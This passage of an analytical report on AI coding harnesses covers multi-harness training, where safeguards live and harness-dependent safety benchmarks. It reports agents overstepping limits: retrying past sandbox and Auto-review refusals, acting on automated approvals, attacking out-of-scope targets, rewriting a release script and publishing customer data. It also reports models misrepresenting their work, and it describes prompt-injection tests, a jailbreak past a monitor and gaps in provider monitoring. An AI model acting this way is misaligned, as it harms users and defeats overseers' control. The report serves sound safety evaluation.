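The speed difference matters more when a person is waiting. With GPT-5.5, the median completed run took 280 seconds in OpenAI's harness and 420 in deepagents. Over ten requests, the difference would add more than 23 minutes of waiting. Vats and Golev also counted turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two of these per task and Goose fewer than one. Some may contain useful reasoning, but a user still has to wait for them and perhaps read them.

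Long sessions are also largely untested. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes, and Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash compacted the conversation in only 8 of Liu and Han's 45 runs. A developer who works with an agent all afternoon would depend much more on compaction and saved reasoning.

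## DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and training for many harnesses

DeepSeek launched DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. It trained the model to work in many harnesses, unlike Cursor, which trained Composer to work in one. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run it in a harness that the company has never seen and can't adjust.

DeepSeek used familiar training methods. After pretraining the model, it fine-tuned it, trained it with RL, and then used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of "teacher" models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all the gains from the stages after pretraining to better data and environments.

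### Making the tasks and tools

Each of DeepSeek's training tasks consists of a problem, an environment and a way to check the result. The company trains its models to write these tasks, and rewards them when a task is difficult and free of serious errors.

Coding tasks come from popular GitHub projects and from the recorded sessions of employees and outside partners, especially sessions in which the model did badly. One agent checks that a project runs in a container, picks a starting point in its history and designs a new feature, such as support for a second currency in an invoicing program. It also specifies what should start working and what must not break. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their trajectories, looking for errors and loopholes. If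 it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the checks start again.

Tests like these grade the finished code, however the model edited it, so the same task can be used in any harness.

For office work, DeepSeek built a large set of mocked tools, which imitate both common business applications and specialised internal systems. The tools copy the interfaces DeepSeek sees in its users' sessions, including the input formats, the output structure and the rules the software enforces. For example, a mocked expenses system might require dates in a certain format and reject claims over a limit.

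This variety could prevent the kind of failure that Kim and colleagues caused by merging the tools in their household simulator. A model trained on many schemas can't rely on a few memorized tool names, so it has to use the descriptions.

### Training in several harnesses

DeepSeek also ran RL in different harnesses. One series of runs used only the company's own DeepSeek Harness in Minimal mode, which gives the model a single shell tool. Another used several versions of Claude Code together. A third combined OpenCode, Pi and two more modes of DeepSeek Harness: Standard, which starts with 26 tools, and PTC, in which the model writes TypeScript programs that call the tools. The model therefore practised similar work through shell commands, separate tool calls and short programs.

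The harness and its tools run in a sandbox, while a separate worker program manages each attempt and converts its record to a common format for training. DeepSeek could therefore add harnesses without changing the RL algorithm.

DeepSeek also merged models trained in different harnesses, combining their parameters into one model, and started the next training run from that model. If one copy had improved in Claude Code and another in OpenCode, the merged model could keep some of both improvements. DeepSeek reports that merging raised scores and reduced token use.

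### Results in eight configurations

DeepSeek then tested the finished model in six harnesses, using its own harness in three modes. The table gives pass rates in percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. The third column shows whether DeepSeek names the configuration in its accounts of the RL runs.

| Harness | Main tools | Named in RL runs | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
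|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Shell only | No | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Shell only | Yes | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 26 tools | Yes | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | Its own tools | Yes | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | TypeScript programs | Yes | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | Files, shell and search | Yes | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | Adapted versions of its tools | No | 65.6 | 84.1 |
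| OpenCode | Files, shell and delegation | Yes | 65.5 | 85.0 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | | | **8.7** | **6.5** |

The model, tasks and sampling settings were the same throughout. Every run used the highest reasoning effort, a context window of a million tokens and at most 500 rounds. The model attempted each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench task three times.

In its worst harness, the model keeps 88% of its best DeepSWE score and 93% of its best Terminal-Bench score. Nex-N1, an older and much smaller model that also trained on a mixture of formats, kept only 31% of its best score on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's model has no drop that large in any of these harnesses, which supports the company's claim that its abilities "transfer well".

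In DeepSeek's main results, the model scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. DeepSeek ran it in mini-swe-agent for that score to match the benchmark's official setup. In the other seven configurations, the model scored below both rivals' figures, though the rivals might also do worse there.

The two harnesses with only a shell did best on both benchmarks. They averaged 73.4% on DeepSWE, compared with 67.5% for the other six configurations, and 90.5% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 85.8%. DeepSeek's long series of RL runs in Minimal mode may have made the model especially good with a shell, or the extra tools and longer prompts of the other harnesses may make it perform worse.

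Codex and mini-swe-agent are the best available test of how the model handles unfamiliar harnesses, but their results conflict. The model did very well in mini-swe-agent, which closely resembles the Minimal mode it trained in. In Codex, it got its lowest score on Terminal-Bench and almost its lowest on DeepSWE. But it scored about the same in OpenCode, which it had trained in, so unfamiliarity may not explain the low scores. DeepSeek also changed Codex's tool schemas for the test, so the scores don't show how the model would handle the original schemas.

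DeepSeek also tested four releases of Claude Code. Scores ranged from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench. These ranges include random variation and any effect of the updates, so most of the larger differences between harnesses are probably real. The main table uses the release that did best on DeepSWE, but the average of the four is only 0.9 points lower.

The ranking also depends on how much the model reasons. DeepSeek compared three of the configurations at lower effort settings. On DeepSWE, Minimal mode had the lowest score of the three at the lowest effort and gained the most as effort increased, but its token use also grew the most. Claude Code's score changed the least. A developer who chose Minimal mode for its score at maximum effort could therefore get worse results than expected after lowering the effort to save money.

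### Whether variety made the difference

DeepSeek says only that the model's robustness is "consistent with" the variety of its training data. To show that the variety caused the robustness, the company would need an ablation, which here means training a model without that variety and keeping everything else the same. It reports no such ablation, and all its results across harnesses come from a model that had the mixed training.

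A large, capable model might cope with new harnesses even without training in many of them. Liu and Han found small average differences between harnesses across seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this model's predecessor. The last stage of training, in which the final model learned from more than 40 teachers, could also have helped. Some kinds of variety could matter more than others. The model might learn to read schemas carefully from mocked business software, while practice in OpenCode might mainly help it use OpenCode.

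A direct test would start with two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one only in Minimal mode and the other in several harnesses, using the same tasks and the same amount of computing. They would then test both in a harness that neither had used. Codex would be a better choice than mini-swe-agent, which is too similar to Minimal mode. If the second copy did better in Codex and no worse in Minimal mode, training in a variety of harnesses would have helped.

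A developer choosing a model can rely on DeepSeek's table to judge how well this model works across harnesses, but without that test, another lab can't tell from the table whether training in four harnesses is worth the effort.

### Recording a harness without changing it

Training in someone else's harness is difficult because RL requires more than a transcript. A model writes in tokens, each with an ID number and a probability, and the algorithm requires the exact tokens the model chose and the probability of each.

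In their experiments with LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues used an algorithm called GSPO, which compares the model being updated with the version that made the attempt:

$$\sigma = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(\tau)}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\tau$ is the attempt, $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that a version of the model assigns to everything it wrote in that attempt, and $n$ is the number of tokens it wrote. If the model hasn't changed, $\sigma$ is 1.

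Suppose a harness removes a space from a tool call before saving it. When the trainer converts the saved text back into tokens, it may get a different token from the one the model wrote. If the original token had a probability of 0.9 and the new one has 0.0001, $\sigma$ falls to about 0.91 in a 100-token attempt, even though the model hasn't changed. Training would also reward or penalise a token that the model never chose.

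A capture proxy avoids this problem by recording the tokens as the model produces them. The harness runs unmodified in a sandbox, but sends its requests to the proxy instead of the usual provider. The proxy passes each request to the model in training, records the token IDs and probabilities, and returns the reply in the format the harness expects. When the run ends, tests grade the code, and the trainer updates the model using the recorded tokens. Thangarajah and colleagues' DCAS worked similarly, but for fine-tuning.

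The proxy must also track how the harness changes the conversation. In LEGO-RL, it matches the messages in each new request against those it has already recorded. If the harness has replaced old messages with a summary of its own, the model still reads the summary, but training doesn't treat the summary as something the model wrote. The proxy keeps subagents' calls separate and leaves out anything it can't match reliably.

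Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with this system. Its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 6.8 to 3.8 points. These results show that existing harnesses can serve as training environments. Because all three were used in training, the results aren't evidence about how the model performs in new harnesses.

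ClawGym II, another such system, also trained one model in a mixture of harnesses. According to a summary in DAIR.AI Academy's *Reinforcement Learning*, training a Qwen model through OpenClaw raised its pass rate by 10.0 points, and training through Claude Code raised it by 14.8. The summary suggests that mixed training could produce models that generalise across harnesses.

Smaller developers can use this method too. OpenEnv's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)*, a tutorial on Hugging Face, shows how to train a model inside the unmodified Pi agent with two GPUs, one to run the model and one to train it. The model solves programming problems, and its reward is the share of hidden tests it passes. The developer writes three short functions to calculate the reward, select the turns to train on, and filter out side requests, such as the harness's request for a conversation title. FineEnvs'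 *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* is about training open models in many harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

Training in a real harness can also teach a model bad habits. Many harnesses repair malformed tool calls, or give the model a hint and let it continue. If the run then succeeds, training rewards the malformed call along with the rest of the run. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* tested 13 deliberately malformed calls in four public RL frameworks, and most of the calls still ran.

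To keep training stable, Snowflake ended an attempt with no reward at the first invalid call, and checked the raw tokens as well as the repaired version. With the raw check, training no longer collapsed. The same check could also help with portability. A model that learned in a forgiving harness to leave out a bracket would seem competent there but fail in a harness with a stricter parser. SWE-Lego's failure in OpenCode shows how much a model's performance can drop when a harness can't parse its calls.

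### Staying portable with a harness to sell

A company that sells only a model wants it to work in whatever harness its customers use. AI Central's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience* gives the example of LongCat-2.0, an open model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It appeared anonymously on OpenRouter in late April 2026 and became the most-used model there in Hermes Agent, the second most-used in Claude Code and the third in OpenClaw. These rankings count calls, so they show that developers chose the model but don't measure how well it adapted to each harness. It was also much cheaper than GPT-5.5.

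AI Central argues that harnesses have adopted common protocols, that developers can change models by editing one line of configuration, and that the profitable part of the business is now the harness. The claim about changing models is too optimistic, because Cursor and Warp had to rewrite prompts and tools for Codex models, and even DeepSeek's model varies by 8.7 points across harnesses. But if AI Central is right about profits, model developers have a reason to build their own harnesses and then train their models for them.

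DeepSeek already has its own harness, but its model doesn't consistently score higher in it than in others. The model scored 0.7 points higher in the harness's Standard mode than in Claude Code on DeepSWE, but 2.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench. It scored higher in Minimal mode than in either of those, but it did about as well in mini-swe-agent as in Minimal mode.

The company has also started training for a feature of its own harness. In Agent Team mode, a lead agent uses special tools to create teammates, send them messages and assign work on a shared task board. DeepSeek trained the model for this mode with RL, adding a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slow coordination. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs from scratch, teams produced a nearly complete program within eight hours in 30.0% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for single agents.

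DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and the gain may not come from the special training, since a team of agents can do more work than one agent in the same time. Even so, someone who runs the model in Pi or mini-swe-agent doesn't get those tools. Another harness could copy them, as some have copied `apply_patch`, but its developers would have to follow DeepSeek's design. The model could remain portable for ordinary coding while its newest abilities work best in DeepSeek's own harness.

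DeepSeek has good reasons to keep training its model in other companies' harnesses. Customers can easily switch to another open model if DeepSeek's gets worse in the harness they use. Some of DeepSeek's training tasks also come from partners' sessions, and if those partners all moved to DeepSeek Harness, the company would learn less about how its model fails in other harnesses.

Open weights also let harness makers adapt the model to their own harnesses. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) promotes adapting a model to the user's chosen harness to improve performance and lower cost. If that becomes cheap and reliable, DeepSeek could do less cross-harness training and leave more of the work to harness makers.

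## Which safeguards belong to the model and which to the harness

A harness also limits what a model can do, and those limits no longer apply when a developer calls the model from another program. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their safeguards in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for codex-1 lists three safeguards against a user who asks for malware: safety training, a sandbox without network access, and monitoring. Each works in a different place, so changing the harness affects each differently.

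| Safeguard | Where it works | Same model in another harness, through the API | Open weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse malware and ignore injected instructions | The model | Stays | Stays, unless someone retrains the model |
| Rules against destructive commands, or about when to ask the user | Text the harness sends | Lost unless the developer copies it | Lost unless the developer copies it |
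| Sandbox, network limits and approval prompts | The harness program | Lost unless the developer builds them | Lost unless the developer builds them |
| Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | The provider's servers | Mostly stays | Lost |

### What the training covers

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers GPT-5-Codex, separates "model-level" from "product-level" safeguards. As a model-level safeguard, OpenAI generated prompts, code and simulated environments involving malware. It then trained the model to refuse some requests, give only background or defensive help with others, and still assist with legitimate work that uses similar techniques. GPT-5-Codex scored 100% on a set of malware requests chosen by OpenAI's policy experts, and codex-1 scored 98%.

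OpenAI also trained GPT-5-Codex to ignore prompt injections in coding tasks. In a test built for the Codex environment, the model ignored 98% of the injections, the same share as codex-1. Some of these attacks were mild, such as telling the agent to stop working or to give "HACKED!" as its final answer, so the score is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker trying to steal a password.

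Newer models have faced harder tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled" version of Astra, so the 8.5% may partly reflect safeguards outside the model.

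Training can also make a safeguard worse from one release to the next. OpenAI describes its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. A developer whose harness has few protections of its own is more exposed to such changes.

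### What Codex and Claude Code enforce

Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox. In the cloud version, the sandbox is a container on OpenAI's machines. On a user's own computer, Codex CLI uses operating system features, such as Seatbelt on a Mac. By default, both versions block network access and let the agent edit files only in the current project. Users can allow particular websites in the cloud version, and in the local one they can approve commands that have to run outside the sandbox.

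These limits work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. If a prompt injection causes the model to try to send out a password file, Codex's default sandbox blocks the connection. In a third-party harness that runs commands directly on the developer's computer, the same attempt succeeds, and the developer has to change their passwords.

Claude Code normally asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something, and users can write rules that allow or forbid particular actions. In auto mode, a separate model makes many of these decisions for the user. Claude Code also has a sandbox that restricts the files and network addresses its shell commands can reach. A developer who calls Claude from a different harness gets none of these protections. The Agent SDK makes it easier to keep the permission controls because it includes Claude Code's loop, but the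 developer still chooses the settings.

Claude Code inserts reminders during a run, and a copy of its opening prompt would not include them. These reminders are weaker protection because they are text that Claude can disregard.

These harness controls do little against a malicious user, who can turn them off. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking abilities for OpenAI, it ran the model in Codex CLI with the `dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` setting. The sandbox and approval prompts mainly protect users from the model's mistakes and from instructions planted by other people. Stopping someone who wants to write malware depends on the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring, which both remain when that person changes harness.

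### Asking to leave the sandbox

The shell tool that OpenAI recommends for Codex models has two arguments for requesting permission. If the model needs to download a package and the sandbox blocks the network, it can send a call like this:

```
{
  "command": "npm install date-fns",
  "workdir": "/app",
  "with_escalated_permissions": true,
  "justification": "Download the date-fns package so that the tests can run."
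}
```

The harness can then show the user the command and the one-sentence reason, and run it outside the sandbox only if the user agrees.

A third-party harness might offer a shell tool that accepts only a command and a folder. If the harness has no sandbox, `npm install` runs immediately without asking anyone. If it has a sandbox, the command fails, and the tool has no argument for requesting an exception. The model could explain the problem in ordinary text, but many harnesses would treat that as the end of the job. It could also give up or look for another way to get the package.

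OpenAI doesn't say how often the model used these two arguments in training. If it used them often, a harness without them takes away its usual way of asking for permission. Adding them to the tool schema is easy, but the developer also has to write the code that asks the user. A harness that treated `true` as permission would let the model approve its own requests.

The wording of a refusal may matter too. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If it blocks one, it returns a message telling the agent not to try anything substantially similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. It exploited a gap in a badly configured Auto-review in 0.3% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did neither.

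Both models did worse when the barrier came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The gap between the two tests doesn't measure the effect of the message, because the tasks and scoring also differed. A safer alternative was acceptable after an Auto-review refusal, while finding another route counted as a failure in the second test. But a third-party harness that returns only an error gives the model less guidance than Auto-review does, so Astra's perfect score may not apply there.

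An approval request also needs someone to answer it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges. Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. If a harness runs overnight and answers every question with "please continue", a model could ask for permission and then act without any person having approved.

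### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Suppose a user has spent an hour changing `prices.py` by hand and hasn't committed the changes. An agent working on a different bug finds that the tests fail because of this half-finished work. Running `git checkout -- prices.py` would make the tests pass again by restoring the earlier version of the file, but it would also erase the user's changes.

OpenAI's recommended prompt for Codex models tells the model never to revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks, and to ignore unrelated changes in other files. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop immediately and ask the user what to do. The prompt also forbids destructive commands such as `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user requests or approves them, and forbids amending a commit unless the user asks for it.

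A developer who replaces the prompt with a general one for all models drops all these rules. The change causes no errors, and a benchmark is unlikely to reveal it because benchmark tasks rarely include a person editing the same files. A sandbox that limits edits to the project folder may not protect the user's work, since that work is in the same folder.

GPT-5.3-Codex has some protection against destructive actions even without Codex CLI's prompt. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across a user's edits. During RL, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also added instructions to Codex CLI so that the model asks about the conflict before continuing. In another harness, the model should still tend to preserve the edits, but it may be less likely to stop and ask. OpenAI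 built a new test of destructive actions to check its changes, but its description of the test doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

A developer could copy the rules into the new prompt and also make the harness reject those git commands. Neither fully protects the user, because the model could cause the same loss by overwriting the file with its edit tool. Saving a copy of the project before each run would let the user recover the work in either case.

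OpenAI's own products also include a developer prompt meant to stop the model from deceiving users, for example by claiming it ran tests when it hadn't. Third-party harnesses don't get this prompt automatically. The prompt could be useful with the GPT-6.2 models. According to the card that thezvi quotes, they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

### The same model with and without the instructions

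OpenAI has measured how much its confirmation policy changes its models' behaviour. The policy is a set of safety instructions that tells an agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. OpenAI tested four models with and without the policy in simulated workplace applications, such as email, web browsing and sales software. It made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

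The table gives the percentage of harmful outcomes that the user hadn't authorised. Lower is safer.

| Model | All harmful outcomes: without policy | With policy | Unauthorised transactions: without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 | 33.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

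The instructions prevented more than half of the harmful outcomes for the GPT-5.6 models. A developer who left them out of a harness running GPT-5.6 Sol could expect unauthorised transactions about five times as often on tasks like these. For Astra, the overall difference was only 0.4 points, and its rate of leaking data was slightly higher with the instructions (4.5%) than without them (4.3%). OpenAI gives no margins of error for this comparison, so differences this small may be due to chance.

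Astra without the policy had a lower overall rate than any of the older models with it, although GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra made fewer unauthorised transactions with the policy. Astra seems to have learned in training much of what the GPT-5.6 models needed from the prompt, which makes it safer to use in a harness whose developer forgot the policy. But these were office and browser tasks, so the figures can't be applied directly to coding in Codex CLI or elsewhere.

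The UK AISI simulations are a reason not to generalise from Astra's small difference. In those hacking challenges, internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra took out-of-scope actions, including attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). With an explicit restriction, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so its behaviour on a real network could differ, but the comparison shows a newer model can still depend heavily on what the harness or the user tells it.

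### Monitoring on the provider's servers

Some safeguards apply to every request a provider receives, whichever harness sent it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to judge whether they are dangerous. OpenAI can then send risky requests to a less capable model, have a person review the account, or ban it.

This monitoring makes many mistakes. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. Testers at UK AISI took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that, with up to 200 attempts allowed, got past both the model and this monitor on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI argues that people who get past both still risk detection through their accounts.

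The model maker's monitoring still applies in a third-party harness, but the harness may handle blocked requests less well. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as with earlier models. This also affected harmless requests, so OpenAI added an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry with a weaker model. Other harnesses have to provide their own alternative. If a harness company sends all its customers' requests through one account, it can attach a "safety identifier" for each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one person without disrupting the others.

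Some safeguards depend on both the model's training and the provider's decisions. OpenAI trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy on request, and turns this policy on for accounts it considers high-risk.

With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring its customers' agents for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data or using credentials without permission. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action first, so some harm can happen before it intervenes.

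How well this monitor works depends partly on how the harness connects to OpenAI:

| Connection | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Codex and ChatGPT | Follow the whole run and pause or end it; in some products, the user can review the problem and resume |
| Responses API, with saved reasoning or a WebSocket connection | Follow the whole run and pause or end it; the user can't resume a stopped conversation |
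| Responses API, with neither | Check each request and send alerts, but not link the requests together or pause the run automatically |
| Chat Completions | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor there |

OpenAI leaves out Chat Completions because Astra, like GPT-5.4, can't combine reasoning with tools there. The third row matters more for a modern harness. If the harness's developer sends each request separately, perhaps to keep control of the conversation history, OpenAI can still notice a single dangerous command but is less able to notice a harmful plan spread over twenty harmless-looking ones. The choice of connection thus affects how well a provider can supervise its model, as well as how well the model performs.

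When someone runs an open model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their own hardware, no provider monitors the requests. The remaining safeguards are the model's training and whatever the harness adds. A careful company might run its own classifier alongside the model, but someone who wanted to misuse the model would have no reason to, and could also train it further to remove its refusals. A hosting company can still monitor the same model when it runs on the company's servers, so monitoring is lost only when someone runs the public weights privately.

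### What the cards report about the harness

A developer who uses a third-party harness needs to know which safeguards were active in a published test. OpenAI's system cards often give part of this information. OpenAI ran the prompt-injection test for GPT-5-Codex in the Codex environment, but it doesn't name a harness for the malware test. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it reports refusals in ordinary conversations and adds that these tests don't reflect the real risks of a coding model.

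OpenAI describes Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex more precisely, naming Codex CLI, the reasoning setting, the disabled sandbox and the point at which the harness compacted the conversation. However, Irregular used its own harness for at least one of the older models it compared. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the network-attack challenges and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 68%. If GPT-5.2-Codex also ran in Irregular's harness, some of that difference could come from the harness.

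OpenAI tested Astra for deception without the developer prompt that its own products include, so the test conditions were closer to those in a third-party harness. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did. Because OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, the result is more useful for comparing the models than for predicting how often either will mislead a user.

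OpenAI's largest test used the native harness. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete it in the production version of Codex with its normal system prompt. Another model simulated the tool results. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a deployment script allowed releases only from the main branch, and Astra rewrote it to make an exception.

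These rates are low, but they come from OpenAI's staff using OpenAI's harness, and Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the runs. OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. It also warns that finding no failures in its tests of restrictions doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction in other settings. OpenAI doesn't claim that the Codex figures hold in OpenCode or any other third-party harness, and a developer would have to repeat the tests there to find out.

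## How measured safety changes with the harness

In 2026, several research groups ran the same models in more than one harness and counted how often the models did harm. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing native harnesses. The researchers ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and both in three third-party harnesses.

### Claude and GPT models in their native harnesses

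The benchmark has 212 software tasks, each with a built-in risk, such as leaking a secret, deleting someone's data or installing an unsafe package. In some tasks the user asks for the harmful step, and in others the prompt for it comes from something the agent reads, such as a project file or a search result. Each task runs in its own container with fake credentials, and a program then checks whether the harm happened. For example, it might check a server's records to see whether a secret arrived there, which the agent's transcript might not show.

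An agent may do little harm just because it can't do the work, so each task has a harmless "twin". In one task, the user asks the agent to merge some code, but a required check has failed. In the twin, the check passes. An agent that merges the code in the twin but stops in the risky version can evidently do the job.

Every model attempts both versions four times in each harness. A task counts towards the ASR only if the model completes the twin all four times, and it counts as harmful if at least one of the four risky runs causes harm. In Claude Code, 195 tasks counted for Claude Opus 4.8, and it caused harm on about 41 of them, or 20.9%. Because one harmful run in four is enough, the ASR is higher than the rate of harm in a single run. Across all its harnesses, Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 25.4%, while a single run caused harm 19.1% of the time.

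The table gives the ASR in percent, with the share of twins completed all four times in brackets.

| Model | Native harness | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 (92.0) | 65.2 (93.4) | 50.8 (84.4) | 57.1 (92.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9 (92.0) | 28.7 (95.3) | 23.7 (83.5) | 27.7 (92.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4 (97.2) | 68.4 (98.6) | 66.5 (95.8) | 64.1 (98.6) |
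| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6 (97.2) | 60.8 (98.6) | 56.5 (94.8) | 57.4 (99.1) |

The native harness isn't consistently safer. Claude Code had the lowest ASR for Opus 4.8 and the second lowest for Opus 4.6, but Codex had the highest for both GPT models. Many of the gaps are small. With Opus 4.8, the gap between Claude Code and OpenCode is five or six tasks, and the two harnesses didn't qualify on the same set of tasks. Changing the model made a bigger difference. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8's ASR was 31.9 points lower than Opus 4.6's, while no change of harness in the table changed a model's ASR by more than 14.4 points.

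Feng and colleagues ran seven models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic in both Codex and Claude Code. They didn't run Claude in Codex or GPT models in Claude Code, because each harness discards the other company's saved reasoning. Five of the seven models had a higher attack success rate in Codex, including GLM-5.3 (77.0%, compared with 42.7% in Claude Code). Qwen3.8-Max had a lower rate in Codex (24.3%) than in Claude Code (33.3%). The GPT models' results in Codex may therefore have more to do with Codex than with how OpenAI trained the models.

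One possible cause is Codex's system prompt, which tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. mini-swe-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make internal files available for download without a login. Kimi recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but reasoned that it couldn't stop to ask because its instructions told it to work autonomously and the approval policy was "never". It then published the files. In another Codex run of the same task, Kimi decided that working autonomously didn't mean ignoring safety, and stopped.

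The approval policy was "never" because the researchers had turned approvals off. In Codex's default configuration, Kimi could have asked.

The amount of reasoning also differed between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at low effort in Codex but at medium effort in mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, which might explain why it did more harm in Codex. Effort wouldn't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which ran at medium effort in all three harnesses and still had its highest ASR in Codex, 2.0 and 3.9 points above the other two. Claude Code set effort to high, which could account for some of its advantage. In a separate test of Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent, turning on adaptive thinking reduced the share of harmful runs from 27% to 23%, although the temperature setting changed at the same time.

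Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, found the opposite pattern for the two companies' harnesses. Their agents edited office files for a user who made several harmless requests and then a risky one. GPT-5.3-Codex put a file into an unsafe state in 23.1% of the risky cases in the researchers' own minimal harness and 3.8% in Codex. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 20.5% in the minimal harness and 24.4% in Claude Code.

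Neither result is strong evidence about native training. GPT-5.3-Codex also made hardly any of the harmless edits in Codex, and its score on a measure that combines usefulness with safety fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. A blocked or badly connected editing tool would have the same effect. Haiku's increase is about six of 156 cases, and Haiku also made more of the harmless edits in Claude Code.

### Why the harness may matter more for stronger models

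Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. They looked at individual tasks in mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi, the three harnesses they ran every model in. A weak model such as Qwen3.5-4B caused harm on 89% to 98% of its tasks, whichever harness it ran in, so a better harness could make few more tasks safe. A stronger model avoids harm on many tasks, and whether it does so on a given task can depend on the harness.

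The Kimi K3 example suggests a possible explanation. An instruction about when to stop can change a model's decision, but only if the model notices the danger.

This pattern is hard to see in the overall rates. Across the three harnesses, the gap between a model's highest and lowest ASR averages 9.9 points for the two models that Feng and colleagues class as weaker and 7.8 points for the nine stronger ones. That doesn't contradict their finding, because changes on individual tasks can cancel out. But some of those changes must be due to chance, because 12% of task-harness combinations with Opus 4.8 gave mixed results over four identical runs.

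A few strong models' ASR did vary a great deal between harnesses. GLM-5.3's ASR was 28.4% in mini-swe-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the twins in both. A developer who tested its safety in mini-swe-agent and then moved it to Codex with these settings would badly underestimate its ASR, and an ordinary coding benchmark might show no change.

### Two models that trade places

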